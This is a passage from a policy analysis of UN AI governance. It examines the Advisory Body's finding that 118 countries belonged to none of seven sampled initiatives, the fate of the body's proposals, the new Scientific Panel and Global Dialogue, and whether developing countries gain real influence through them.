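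Thirteen members, a third of the total, worked in the Global South, on a generous count that includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That share was about the same as on the 2018-19 panel. Four of the thirteen worked in Africa, in Egypt, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Nine members worked for American organisations. The Global South's share would be higher if members were counted by nationality, since Gill, for example, is Indian but had his seat as the UN's technology envoy.

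The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also consulted widely, but unevenly across regions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists 47 consultation events in 2024, nearly a third of them in Europe, seven in North America and only two in Africa. Even a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union is listed under Europe. Some of the events were UN meetings that any government could attend, but an African official would usually have had to travel further than a European one.

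### The count of seven and 118

The body's best-known finding is that seven countries belonged to all the AI initiatives it sampled, and 118 belonged to none. The sample had seven initiatives, all from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022-24)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
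- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough on its own. The countries outside all seven were mostly in three of the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
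|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The number seven is largely a result of which initiatives were sampled. The sample included a G7 statement, and the G7 has only seven member countries, so no more than seven could be party to everything. Without that statement, the number would have been nine, because two other countries were party to all six remaining initiatives. Removing the statement would not change the 118, because every G7 country was also party to the other six.

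The figure of 118 depends on what the body excluded: regional agreements, a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. A country that had worked on AI only through the UN or with its neighbours would count as party to nothing. The figures also cannot measure influence, since a government that signed the Bletchley Declaration counts the same as one that drafted it.

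Later versions of the count dropped these limits. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes the World Economic Forum as writing that "118 countries are not party to any significant international AI governance initiative". The original finding is narrower but still serious, because 48 of Africa's 54 countries had no part in the texts that leading AI countries were writing together.

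### What became of the proposals

The body made seven proposals. Two concerned an exchange for technical standards and a framework for the data that companies use to train AI. The other five have had mixed results:

- **Scientific panel.** The body wanted 30 to 50 independent experts to publish an annual report and shorter quarterly ones. Governments created a panel of 40 in August 2025, and the General Assembly appointed its members in 2026.
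- **Policy dialogue.** The body wanted governments and others to meet twice a year. The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, more than ten months after governments agreed to create it.
- **Capacity network.** Training centres linked to the UN would have shared teachers, computing power and data. Governments acknowledged the gaps in August 2025 but left the solutions to later discussions, as Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, pointed out.
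- **Global fund.** The body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. In its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, the Global Center on AI Governance, an African think tank, was still asking for a dedicated fund for computing power before the Dialogue met.
- **UN AI office.** The closest equivalent is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of the technology envoy's office and covers more than AI.

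Governments moved fastest on the two proposals that mainly required meetings and reports, and made less progress on the two that would have given poorer countries computing power, training and money.

The body's own figures suggest why an AI fund would struggle to raise money. The Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for development goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Even the lower estimate for the AI fund was six times that amount. Private companies had given the existing fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or early 2024. The estimates for the AI fund were less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but no company or government had a duty to pay.

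### How governments set up the Scientific Panel

All 193 member states agreed on 26 August 2025 to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Mwaniki (2025) reports in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* that Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Developing countries therefore helped design these bodies, whereas most developing countries had no part in the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample.

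Civil society had much less access. Rahimi-Midani, a Costa Rican-Iranian environmental scientist, wrote that governments invited companies, academics, campaigners and affected communities only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. He feared that the Dialogue could become an "intergovernmental echo chamber", and consulting governments first carries the same risk.

Governments also disagreed about who should control the selection of experts. Iran said it had to stay firmly under the authority of member states, and Rahimi-Midani reported that others quietly shared this view. The resolution instead had the Secretary-General run an open nomination process. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries applied for the 40 places. One of those chosen was Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, who has described his mission as making sure Africans have agency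 in technological revolutions.

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, and the members must come from at least 20 countries. But the rule does not limit how many can work in the same country. A Nigerian, a Brazilian and an Indian could all serve while working at different universities in California. They might know their home countries well, but their research funding and daily contacts would come from the United States.

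The panel's main task is to write an annual report on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. The report could help small governments most, because a ministry without AI researchers otherwise depends on what companies tell it. The Advisory Body hoped for this, and also wanted the panel to examine uses of AI in farming, health and education. Poorer countries will gain less if the panel writes mainly about the most advanced models, which few of them can build or test.

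### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) calls it the UN's first universal platform for discussing AI governance and notes that it is not a regulator. According to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said member states had given the Dialogue four priorities: trustworthy AI, closing capacity gaps, governance across borders, and basing AI on human rights and international law.

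Guterres opened the meeting by calling for safety, accountability and wider access. "If AI is to be global, it must be fair," he said, as quoted in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). He also warned that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Civil society was more visible than in the negotiations. On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima, a programme director at APC, gave a keynote during the part of the meeting for senior government representatives, according to APC (2026). One keynote is a small share of the time, but time was short for everyone, since three-minute speeches from all 193 member states would have taken more than nine and a half hours.

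The meeting produced mostly shared principles. Global Network Initiative's *From Dialogue to Action*, a participant's account, praises the meeting's explicit recognition that AI governance should rest on international human rights standards. It adds that privacy, accountability and non-discrimination matter especially where institutions and rules are still developing. But governments and companies still had no consensus on AI's risks, the safeguards it needed or who should set them, according to the summary of Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (September 2026).

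### Whether a seat is enough

Supporters of the new bodies argue that developing countries need a place to speak before they can change anything. Gill told Cheney in February 2026 that the Scientific Panel could help shift power and opportunity towards the Global South. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa was more cautious. Quoted in the organisation's *UN establishes AI governance institutions* (2025), he welcomed having venues to direct the world's attention to AI, but said people would have to work hard there to keep fairness and economic justice at the centre.

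Others stress what countries lack at home. The Stimson Center's policy brief *Priorities for Africa*, which uses Kenya and Ethiopia as examples, argues that global governance is critical but insufficient because people experience AI's harms locally. It recommends national bodies to oversee AI and more cooperation among developing countries. Rahimi-Midani thought the gap between advanced AI powers and developing countries would widen without firm commitments on money, training and knowledge transfer.

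Computing power is the clearest example of what developing countries lack. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that they hosted none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models, though it called this a rough measure because many such clusters are of limited use for advanced AI. It proposed a basic minimum of computing power for poorer countries, since it thought promising them the most advanced equipment was unrealistic when even rich countries struggled to get it.

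A health ministry that wants to buy an AI system for reading chest X-rays would need both kinds of help. The Scientific Panel could tell it how such systems tend to fail, and its minister could compare experiences with other buyers at the Dialogue. But to find out whether the system works for its own patients, the ministry needs local X-rays, doctors to check the results and computers to run the tests. It also needs a regulator that can refuse the product. Without these, it has to trust the seller, even with help from the Panel and the Dialogue.

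The seat still has some value, even though the sceptics are right about this ministry. Poor countries are unlikely to get a global fund unless they can press for one, and the Dialogue lets them do so in front of the governments that would have to pay. The risk is that those governments will treat the meeting as a substitute for the money. The order of events so far supports this worry, since governments agreed on the panel and the Dialogue in 2025 and postponed the question of capacity.

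Universal membership can also slow the UN's work. In an interview with Carnegie Council about why UN progress on technology was slow, Gill said that the equality of states gives every country a say but involves a trade-off. Powerful governments that lose patience can turn to smaller groups, and Sambuli warned in 2021 that they do this when a forum cannot enforce decisions. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI as a subject throughout the UN's high-level week that autumn. The Security Council has only 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions. If it became the main forum for AI security, most developing countries would again be left out.

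### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Al Jazeera reported that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year, with independent oversight.

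The Advisory Body had been more cautious in 2024. Its members considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend one. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for it and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also said this could change if the risks grew, for example if developers came close to building AI that people could not control.

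A year is short for such a negotiation. Governments took at least six months just to agree on the terms of a panel and a forum, neither of which can bind anyone. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep governments to his timetable. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) called the choice of that successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

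A binding framework would give developing countries more bargaining power than the Dialogue, because governments that want their agreement would have to offer something in return. The Advisory Body described the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since countries there accept nuclear safeguards and receive technical help with peaceful uses of nuclear power. It warned that the comparison is limited because AI is easier to hide than nuclear material and much of it belongs to private companies. But a similar bargain could link safety rules to the computing power and training that governments have so far put off. Small delegations would still have to follow the talks closely enough to ask for such a bargain, and a one-year deadline would make that harder.
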